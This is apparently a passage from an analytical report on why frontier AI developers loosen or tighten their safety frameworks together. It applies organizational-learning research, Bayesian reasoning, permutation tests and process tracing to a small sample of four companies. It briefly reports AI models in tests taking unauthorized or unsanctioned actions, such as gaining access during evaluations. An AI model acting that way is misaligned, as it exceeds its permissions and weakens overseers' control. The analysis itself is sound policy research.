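The cost of the delay helps only a little. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Both could be right, because Amodei was describing the commercial cost to Anthropic and the forecasters were describing the benefit to everyone else. A six-week delay passes the cost test for sincerity even if it hardly makes the world safer.

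### Whether organizations learn from others' failures

Other companies could plausibly have learned from OpenAI's breach, partly because researchers have measured such learning elsewhere. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied orbital rocket launches from Sputnik in 1957 into the early 2000s, a period with more than 4,000 attempts. They examined how a launch's chance of failure depended on the earlier failures and successes of the launching organization and of others. Organizations learned more from failures than from successes, and forgot the lessons of failure more slowly. They also learned from other organizations' failures.

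Kim and Miner (2007) did similar work on American commercial banks in *Vicarious Learning from the Failures and Near-Failures of Others*. They had plenty of cases, because more than 1,600 federally insured banks failed or needed government help between 1980 and 1994. They looked at whether each bank survived, and found that banks could learn both from others that had collapsed and from others that had nearly failed but recovered. OpenAI's breach was more like a near-failure because, as Amodei noted, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

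In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied accidents and lesser incidents at American airlines from 1983 to 1997. Airlines whose earlier errors had varied causes later had fewer accidents, apparently because varied causes made them search harder than they would have after a simple verdict such as pilot error. This held mainly for specialist airlines. Generalist airlines learned more from other airlines' experience and from general improvements in technology.

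The airline result suggests why Anthropic could learn more from a rival's incident than from another of its own. All four incidents Anthropic found came from one supplier's environments, which were online by mistake, while OpenAI's breach had a different cause. The comparison is loose, though, because Haunschild and Sullivan measured variety within an airline's own record.

### How such studies separate own experience from others'

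Suppose that F(i,t) is the number of failures organization i has had by time t, and N(t) is the number in the whole industry. Other organizations have then had N(t) − F(i,t). A simple model of the odds that the next attempt fails is:

log odds = a(i) + βF(i,t) + γ[N(t) − F(i,t)]

Here a(i) is the organization's usual level of risk, β is the effect of one more failure of its own, and γ is the effect of one more failure elsewhere. Both are negative if organizations learn. Rearranging gives:

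log odds = a(i) + (β − γ)F(i,t) + γN(t)

N(t) is the same for every organization at any one time, so comparing organizations can show only β − γ, which is how much more they learn from their own failures than from others'. Suppose an organization's odds of failing fall by 10% with each failure of its own and by 4% with each failure elsewhere. If two organizations are identical except that one has had an extra failure, that one has also seen one fewer failure elsewhere, so its odds are only about 6% lower than the other's.

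To find γ itself, a researcher has to see how the whole industry's performance changes as N(t) rises. Better technology and stricter regulation can improve performance over the same years, so the researcher needs a long record in which failures come at irregular intervals. Researchers studying banks can instead compare banks in different places, because a bank in Texas and a bank in Vermont see different numbers of neighbors fail. AI developers lack this variation, since they all read about the same breach on the same day.

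A comparison of the four AI developers has none of these advantages. Four are too few to compare those with many failures to those with few, and their known incidents fall almost entirely within one year. The one disclosure that every company noticed coincided with stronger models, a public campaign and new attention from Washington.

Nobody has a good measure of the outcome either. It is clear whether a rocket reached orbit, but the failure rate in AI tests depends heavily on the conditions. Anthropic's first review found unauthorized access in about one in 23,500 runs, while the UK institute saw unsanctioned actions in about one in five. The tasks were different, and the institute had turned on internet access. If Anthropic's rate falls next year, its models may be behaving better, or the company may just have closed the internet connections.

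A company that learns will also look harder for incidents and find more of them. Anthropic discovered its January incident only because it was preparing records for outside reviewers. On a chart of known incidents, the company that searched 481 million transcripts could easily look worse than one that searched none. Researchers who study rocket launches don't have this problem because failed launches are hard to hide.

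These studies measured whether organizations later failed less often, not whether they changed their policies, however well documented the changes. The evidence so far shows that OpenAI and Anthropic changed their procedures, which may or may not prevent the next breach.

### Why moving together is not a mark of pressure

Simultaneous changes suggest a common shock, but they don't prove that the shock was pressure. During the tightening of 2026, Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure, found incidents it hadn't known about, and repaired what had gone wrong. This looks more like learning than giving in to pressure.

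A defender of the simple inference could argue that loosening is easier to attribute to pressure than tightening is, because competition always rewards the company that tests less and releases sooner, while tightening goes against a company's interests and needs a better reason. This is a fair argument for suspecting pressure when companies loosen. But it rests on a belief about competition, and the dates of the changes add no support, since the argument would apply just as well to a company that loosened alone.

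Competition can also push companies to tighten their safety policies. In November Amodei described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few had done so, he wrote, those companies nearly always became much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, described similar pressure at OpenAI. Freedman told Axios that without a pause, even more of OpenAI's researchers would leave. Competition for staff can therefore make several companies tighten their policies at once, without any new evidence about risk.

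Companies acting at the same time favors shared pressure over shared information as the explanation only if pressure makes them act together more reliably. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that the two explanations are equally likely, and that either would make the companies act within the same few months 80% of the time. Seeing this happen leaves the odds even, at 0.5 × 0.8 to 0.5 × 0.8. In 2026, information produced changes faster than pressure did. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure, while the White House took 70 days to obtain a set of promises and another 65 to put dates on them.

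## How much a sample of four companies can show

Pressure, information, or chance can lead companies to change their safety policies at about the same time. Four companies that never read one another's frameworks will sometimes loosen them in the same year. How often that happens depends on how often each company loosens its framework and how close together the changes must be to count as simultaneous.

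### The chance of a coincidence

Suppose, for illustration, that each company loosens its framework 0.7 times a year on average, at random moments unconnected to the other three. The chance that all four do so at least once in a window of *t* years is:

(1 − e^(−0.7*t*))⁴

Over one year, each company has a chance of about 50%, so the chance for all four is about 6%. The chance for all four falls to 0.8% over six months and rises to 18% over eighteen months.

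The rate of 0.7 is an assumption, but the record suggests a plausible range. Between September 2023 and early December 2026, the four companies had frameworks in force for a total of about ten and a half company-years. In that time they published four revisions that mostly loosened existing commitments, or about 0.4 per company per year, and 13 labeled revisions of all kinds, or about 1.2. The higher rate would be appropriate if a revision counted as a loosening whenever it weakened anything, because every revision that Zhu traced at these companies weakened something.

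| Assumed rate per company | Chance in 6 months | Chance in 12 months | Chance in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 a year | 0.1% | 1% | 4% |
| 0.7 a year | 0.8% | 6% | 18% |
| 1.2 a year | 4% | 24% | 49% |

These figures apply only if the observer picks the window before looking at the dates. Suppose the observer instead divides three years into six half-years and looks for one in which all four companies loosened. At a rate of 0.7, the chance of finding at least one is:

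1 − (1 − 0.0076)⁶ ≈ 4.5%

That is about six times the chance for a single half-year. If the window can start on any day, the chance is higher still, though no more than about 13%. For a one-year window, the same freedom to choose when the window starts raises the chance from 6% to between 18% and 42%.

This mistake is easy to make with the actual record, because all four companies loosened at least one rule within a year. OpenAI loosened its framework on April 15, 2025, Google DeepMind did so in September, and Anthropic did so in February 2026. Meta dropped its "Do not release" rule on April 8, 2026, a week less than a year after OpenAI's change. But nobody chose a one-year window before seeing these dates, and Meta belongs on the list only if the observer looks at that one rule, because its revision as a whole did not mostly loosen its framework.

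The timing of policy revisions also isn't random, because an annual review makes a revision much more likely in any given year. If every review led to a revision and every revision loosened something, all four companies would loosen their policies every year, even if they didn't influence each other or face any common pressure.

### Coincidence against its rivals

Bayes' rule shows how far simultaneous loosening should shift an observer's beliefs. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that three explanations for all four companies loosening in a given year are equally likely: a shared shock, interdependence, and independent decisions. A shared shock and interdependence would each produce this pattern half the time. Independent companies, each loosening at a rate of 0.7 times a year, would produce it 6.4% of the time. These numbers are all illustrative.

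| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of the pattern | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared shock | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Interdependence | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Independent change | 0.33 | 0.064 | 0.06 |

The last column is each prior probability multiplied by the chance of the pattern, then rescaled so that the results add up to 1. Independent change becomes much less likely, but the other two explanations remain equally likely. A fifth company that loosened in the same year would not help tell them apart if its loosening were equally probable under both explanations, which is another form of Manski's reflection problem. The pattern also does not show whether a shared shock was pressure or information.

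Even the case against coincidence is weaker if the observer chose the window after seeing the changes. Suppose the chance of finding four independent loosenings somewhere in the record is 30% rather than 6.4%. The probability of independent change is then 0.3/1.3, or 23%. That is probably too high, because being free to choose the window would also make the pattern easier to find under the other two explanations.

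The calculation also assumes that only one explanation is true. The 2019 addendum to David Collier's 2011 process tracing article notes that rival explanations can exclude one another but can also be coincident, congruent or inclusive. For example, competition might lead one company to loosen its safety policy, and the other three might copy it. An observer can add this combination as a fourth explanation, but it would predict the same cluster of dates.

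### Why four companies cannot pass an ordinary test

Differences in exposure might help distinguish industry-wide pressure from company-specific learning. If a shared shock caused companies to loosen their safety policies, the most exposed companies should have loosened theirs most. A permutation test measures how easily such a match could arise by chance by counting how many ways of labeling the companies as exposed would have matched at least as well.

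If two of the four companies are exposed, they are one of six possible pairs. Even if those two loosened their safety policies most, a pair chosen at random would be the same two companies one time in six. So the test's p-value, the probability of a match at least this good by chance, cannot fall below 1/6, or about 17%, and researchers usually require less than 5%. If only one company is exposed, or only one is unexposed, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4.

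| Companies | Exposed | Possible assignments | Smallest p-value | With one company out of place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 17% | 83% |
| 7 | 3 | 35 | 3% | 37% |
| 12 | 4 | 495 | 0.2% | 7% |

Seven developers have at least two labeled versions of a framework, and twelve have a framework. The last column shows the result if one exposed company does not loosen its framework and an unexposed one does. Even with twelve companies, one such exception pushes the result above 5%.

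Zhu used a permutation test to check whether companies leave more changes unmentioned when they explain a revision in a narrative than when they list the changes. Of the eight revisions with an account, three had narratives and five had lists, so there were 56 ways to assign the two formats to the revisions. By the strict standard, the narratives left 70% of changes unmentioned and the lists left 61%. A gap at least this large appeared in 13% of the assignments, and Zhu concluded that the data could not distinguish the difference from chance.

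### Hundreds of changes but only six revisions

Counting changes to commitments instead of companies gives a larger sample, but the changes are not independent. Excluding Anthropic's small version 3.1, the six revisions that Zhu traced at the four companies contain 212 material changes to existing commitments. The same few people wrote all the changes in a given revision, probably for related reasons, so knowing the direction of one change helps predict the others.

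Survey researchers who interview several people in one household correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which such clustering inflates the variance of an estimate. If *n* is the number of observations, *m* is the average number in each cluster and ρ is the correlation within a cluster, the number of independent observations that would carry the same information is:

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

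The denominator is the design effect. If ρ is 0, changes within one revision are no more alike than changes in different revisions, and all 212 count. If ρ is 1, every change in a revision goes the same way, and the 212 changes are worth only six. Here *m* is 212/6, or about 35.3. With an illustrative correlation of 0.1, the calculation is:

212 / (1 + 34.3 × 0.1) ≈ 48

At a correlation of 0.3, the sample is equivalent to about 19 independent changes. An analysis of variance on Zhu's counts gives a correlation of about 0.23, or about 24 independent changes. That estimate is rough because it comes from only six revisions. The revisions also range from 16 to 60 changes, and the formula somewhat overstates the information in clusters of unequal size.

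The correction nearly triples the margin of error. Of the 212 changes, 79% loosened a commitment. The 95% margin on that figure is about 5.5 percentage points either way if all 212 changes are treated as independent, and about 16 points if they count as only 24 independent changes.

Dependence between cases can make the true standard error much larger than the usual formula gives, even when the dependence is hard to detect. Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, simulated probation officers who became more likely to cite an offender after citing the previous one. In samples of 100 cases, the true standard error was about 50% larger than the formula gave. In a second simulation, officers compared each offender with one of their last four cases, and the true standard error was about 60% larger than the formula gave. The correlation between neighboring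 cases was only about 0.12, and Berk and Freedman thought a researcher would be unlikely to notice the pattern. Influence between AI companies could be just as hard to notice, and the design effect for revisions does not correct for it.

### Mill's methods and Lieberson's objections

Many comparisons of a few cases rely on logical rules rather than statistics. The philosopher John Stuart Mill set out these rules in *A System of Logic* in 1843. Under the method of agreement, if several cases of a phenomenon have only one circumstance in common, that circumstance is its cause or its effect. The method of difference compares a case where the phenomenon occurs with one where it doesn't. If the two cases share every circumstance but one, that circumstance is the effect, the cause, or an indispensable part of the cause.

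In a teaching example from MIT OpenCourseWare, four students fall ill after eating different lunches, and coleslaw is the only food they all had. By the method of agreement, the coleslaw made them ill. If only one student falls ill, and only that student ate coleslaw, the method of difference gives the same answer.

The simple inference uses both rules. When all four companies loosen their policies, competition is taken as the cause because they share it. When one company tightens alone, its test results are taken as the cause because they set it apart. In the coleslaw example, the method of agreement works because the rest of the lunches varied. But the four companies are also all American, hire from the same pool of researchers, train similar models and face many of the same laws, so the method cannot show whether competition or another shared factor caused the loosening.

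Lieberson (1991), in *Small N's and big conclusions*, identified four assumptions needed to draw causal conclusions from comparing a few cases: chance plays no role, measurements contain no errors, the outcome has only one cause, and causes do not interact. He argued that these assumptions normally contradict a realistic view of social processes. All four are doubtful for AI companies.

The method of agreement assumes that the policy changes share one cause. Suppose company A loosens its safety policy because of competition, and company B loosens its policy because one of its tests proved useless. If A had no useless test and B faced no serious competition, neither cause was present in both cases. A researcher using the method would then reject both true causes and attribute the changes to something irrelevant that A and B share, such as a law firm.

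The method of difference can also mislead when two causes have an effect only together. Suppose competition makes a company loosen its safety policy only when one of its models is close to a capability threshold. A and B face the same competition, but only A has a model that close, and only A loosens its policy. Someone using the method of difference would conclude that the model's capability alone explains the change, but A would not have loosened its policy without competition. Anthropic's February 2026 revision may have been such a case, because the company had just found it hard to rule out that a model had reached its AI research threshold, and it also cited what its rivals might do.

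Chance matters because both methods work by elimination, so a single exception is enough to reject a cause. Sekhon (2004), in *Quality Meets Quantity*, discusses Theda Skocpol's argument that foreign threats contributed to the revolutions in France, Russia and China. Sekhon finds the evidence in Barbara Geddes's reply compelling against the claim that a foreign threat is necessary or sufficient for revolution, but shows that the same evidence supports the weaker claim that threats make revolution more likely. Similarly, one company keeping a strict framework in a competitive market doesn't show that competition has no effect. To measure the effect, a researcher needs to compare how often companies loosen their frameworks with and without competition.

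Measurement error matters because the methods need a yes or no for every case. Recoding a single existing commitment in Meta's April 2026 revision would change the result from a slight tightening to a tie. One doubtful case can reverse the conclusion of a study of four companies, though it would hardly matter in a study of a thousand.

Mill knew about some of these limits. Sekhon points out that Mill ridiculed people who reasoned this way about "the affairs of nations" and thought they should go back to studying an easy physical science.

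### Developers that nobody can compare

Comparing framework versions can reveal changes only at companies that have published at least two. Thirteen of the twenty companies that promised to write frameworks have not published a second labeled version, so this method can't show whether they have cut their testing or strengthened their safeguards.

*Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) describes a way to calculate how much missing cases could matter. In its example, researchers observe three of six units, and those three average 0.1. If the average of the other three is within *K* of 0.1, the average of all six must be within *K*/2 of 0.1. The researchers can then report how large *K* has to be before their conclusion changes.

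For an illustration with AI developers, suppose the seven that revised their frameworks loosened by 2 on average, on a scale that also measures changes in practice. The other five of the twelve have unknown changes whose average differs from this by at most *K*. The average change for all twelve is then somewhere between:

−2 − 5*K*/12 and −2 + 5*K*/12

The twelve companies loosened their safety policies on average as long as *K* is less than 4.8. This condition makes the assumption explicit, but an observer still has to judge whether the unseen companies could differ by that much.

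Observers may also pay most attention to the companies that started with the strictest promises. Fournier (2019) describes a similar bias in conservation biology. If researchers choose study sites because a species is abundant there, they are likely to detect a decline even if the whole population is stable, since some of those sites were having an unusually good year. Similarly, an AI company that attracts attention with an unusually ambitious framework could retreat to a more typical one without any new pressure on the industry.

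The comparison also lacks a control, a company that resembles the others but faces no competition. If competition makes every company loosen its safety policies by the same amount, comparing the four shows no difference, just as it would if competition had no effect. Comparing them with a control that didn't loosen its policies would show the effect, but none of the four can serve as a control because they all sell similar products in the same markets.

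Of the companies whose revisions Zhu traced, Naver comes closest to a control, because it hardly competes directly with OpenAI. But it probably wasn't independent of the leading developers. Its 2024 framework, as Zhu quotes it, set a goal of evaluating systems quarterly, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for evaluations every three months, with a safety margin for a sixfold scale-up. The sixfold figure has a different role in each rule, but the resemblance suggests that Naver or its advisers had read Anthropic's policy. Naver dropped its rule in July 2026, after Anthropic had replaced its own in October 2024. Counting the two retreats as separate evidence could therefore run into Galton's problem.

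### Whether the four are the whole population

A defender of the comparison could reply that the four companies may be nearly the whole population of interest rather than a sample, since few other developers train models at the frontier and publish a framework. *Statistical Inference for Apparent Populations* (Berk, Western and Weiss, 1995) calls a dataset an "apparent population" when it contains every unit there is, so that no one could collect more data even in principle.

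The reply is correct for descriptive claims. If Zhu's coding is right, the four companies loosened 167 of the 212 commitments that changed in the six revisions, and that number has no sampling error. The design effect matters only when generalizing beyond those revisions. *Whose Variance Is It Anyway?* (2021) similarly argues that researchers who run significance tests on data from all 50 US states are trying to infer quantities they already know.

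A claim about causes, however, also depends on what the companies would have done in other circumstances. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis*, use the minimum wage to explain the difference. Anyone with data on all 50 states can say exactly how average earnings differ between states with and without a higher minimum wage. But nobody can see what a state would have earned under the other policy. The average causal effect across *n* states is:

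(1/*n*) × the sum of [*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)]

Here *Y*(1) is the outcome for a state with the policy, and *Y*(0) is the outcome for the same state without it. We can only observe one of the two. All four AI companies face competition, so we never observe *Y*(0), the outcome without competition, for any of them.

Even a good experiment on all four companies would leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a researcher could expose two of them to competition at random and protect the other two. Abadie and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the estimated effect, which in this case becomes:

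*S*₁²/2 + *S*₀²/2 − *S*θ²/4

*S*₁² and *S*₀² measure how much companies vary with and without exposure, and *S*θ² measures how much the effect varies between companies. If the first two are both 4 and the effect is the same for every company, the variance is 4 and the standard error is 2. A true effect of 2 would then equal the standard error, even though the researcher had observed the whole population.

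A researcher could still refuse to do statistical inference. Western and Jackman (1994), in *Bayesian Inference for Comparative Research*, accept this as a valid position but argue that a researcher who sees no uncertainty in the data is in effect claiming that events could not have gone differently. They suggest imagining that history started again from the same conditions and asking whether it would produce identical data. For the AI companies, identical data would mean that OpenAI could not have decided against the competitor clause it added in April 2025, even at the last meeting.

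A common alternative is to treat the four companies' histories as random draws from all the histories that might have happened. Berk and Freedman object that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary." Zhu calls the collection of frameworks a census but still reports confidence intervals, which describe the process that produced the revisions.

Western and Jackman prefer to treat probability as a researcher's degree of belief, which doesn't require imagining the study repeated many times. The researcher can also combine the numbers with historical material about each case. This suits a study of four companies, because a single informative document may matter more than any pattern in the dates. But with so little data, two researchers who start with different beliefs may well reach different conclusions.

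### What the remedies cost

The permutation test shows how much adding companies could help. But Mahoney and Terrie (2007), in *Comparative-Historical Analysis in Contemporary Political Science*, warn that even a modest increase in the number of cases can bring in ones where the same cause works differently. They were defending studies of a few countries against critics such as Lieberson. A Korean internet company and a developer that gives its models away may respond differently to a rival's release, in which case their average response describes neither of them. Dropping the unusual companies would leave the researcher with a small sample again.

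Adding clauses is easier but soon stops helping. As the number of changes in each revision grows, the number of independent observations approaches the number of revisions divided by ρ. With six revisions and ρ = 0.23, that limit is about 26, however finely the researcher divides the texts.

Clauses are more useful for comparisons within a single revision. Suppose new research discredits a biology test, and a company then loosens six of its ten clauses on biology but only two of its ten on cyberattacks. A general desire to relax the framework would affect both groups, so the gap of 40 percentage points suggests that something specific to biology mattered. This comparison requires the researcher to know which clauses each cause should affect. The biology clauses might also be the most expensive to keep, which could produce the same gap.

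Differences in exposure help only if they are large. Suppose that each company's change equals a common shock multiplied by its exposure, plus random variation with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the estimated shock is then:

1 / √(sum of squared differences from the average exposure)

If the four exposures are 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, the standard error is about 3.2, so a shock of 2 would be undetectable. If they are 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2, the standard error falls to about 0.63, and the same shock would be easy to detect. Events that affect the companies so unequally are rare. Companies can also choose their exposure, as Meta did by refusing to sign the European code, and the reasons for that choice may also influence their frameworks.

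Fixing predictions in advance solves the problem of the flexible window. If a researcher writes down an event, a deadline and the companies that should react, the chance of a coincidence within six months really is 0.8% at the illustrative rate. Evidence can also accumulate over several predictions. A perfect match between exposure and loosening has a one-in-six chance when two of the four companies are exposed, but three such matches in a row would have a chance of one in 216 if the events were independent. The main drawback is the wait for new events, because researchers cannot use this method on revisions whose dates they already know. The events also may not be independent. If the same two companies are the most exposed each time, a lasting difference between them and the other two could explain all three matches.

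### Process tracing inside one company

The other remedy is to look more closely at a single company. In process tracing, a researcher works out what evidence each possible cause would have left in the decision process, then looks for it. This doesn't require many cases, because one document can distinguish between explanations that predict the same dates.

Researchers classify tests of an explanation by their strength. In a hoop test, they look for evidence that must exist if the explanation is true, so failing counts heavily against the explanation, while passing proves little. In a smoking-gun test, they look for evidence that would be very surprising if the explanation were false. According to BetterEvaluation, passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, while failing weakens it without ruling it out. A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and rules out the others,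 but evidence that strong is rarely available. Weaker clues are called "straws in the wind."

| Explanation | Hoop test | Smoking gun |
|---|---|---|
| Shared pressure | The pressure began before the company decided on the change | A memo weighs the old clause against lost sales or a launch date |
| Shared information | The people drafting the change knew about the new evidence | An early draft cites the evidence and changes only the clauses it undermines |
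| Own learning | The test result came before the decision | The test report recommends the new rule |
| Interdependence | The company could have known about the rival's change | A draft copies the rival's wording |

Public texts are enough for some hoop tests. Anthropic's original policy promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to scale its models outstripped its safety procedures. Zhu found that version 2.0, released in October 2024, instead said Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately. Two senior officials could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic's account of the revision did not mention the change. A narrower promise to pause training stayed in the policy until version 3.0. But Anthropic had begun to soften its position on pausing three months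 before the release of DeepSeek's R1 and the change of government, so neither event can explain that first step.

Smoking guns are more likely to be in internal documents. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* provides step-by-step guidelines for working out how much a piece of evidence should change a researcher's beliefs. Suppose the three explanations for simultaneous loosening still stand at 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. A memo then turns up in which a company decides to loosen a clause before any rival has done so. For illustration, give this a probability of 0.3 under a shared shock or independent change, and 0.05 under interdependence. The probabilities become:

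- **Shared shock:** 0.77
- **Interdependence:** 0.13
- **Independent change:** 0.10

The memo would help distinguish industry-wide pressure from company-specific learning, which no number of matching dates could do. But it would be evidence about only one company, so a researcher would need similar documents from the other three to explain the whole pattern.

Process tracing also depends on documents that the companies control. A company can publish a memo that shows it learned from a test and withhold one about lost sales. The emails between Anthropic and the Pentagon became public only because of a lawsuit, and they concerned military use rather than the framework.

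For the same reason, the absence of an incriminating memo is very weak evidence against pressure. Suppose that if pressure caused a revision, there is a 60% chance that someone wrote a memo admitting it, but only a 1% chance that such a memo would become public. The probability of seeing no memo is then 99.4% if pressure was the cause and 100% if it wasn't. An observer who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should still think them almost equally likely after years without a leak.
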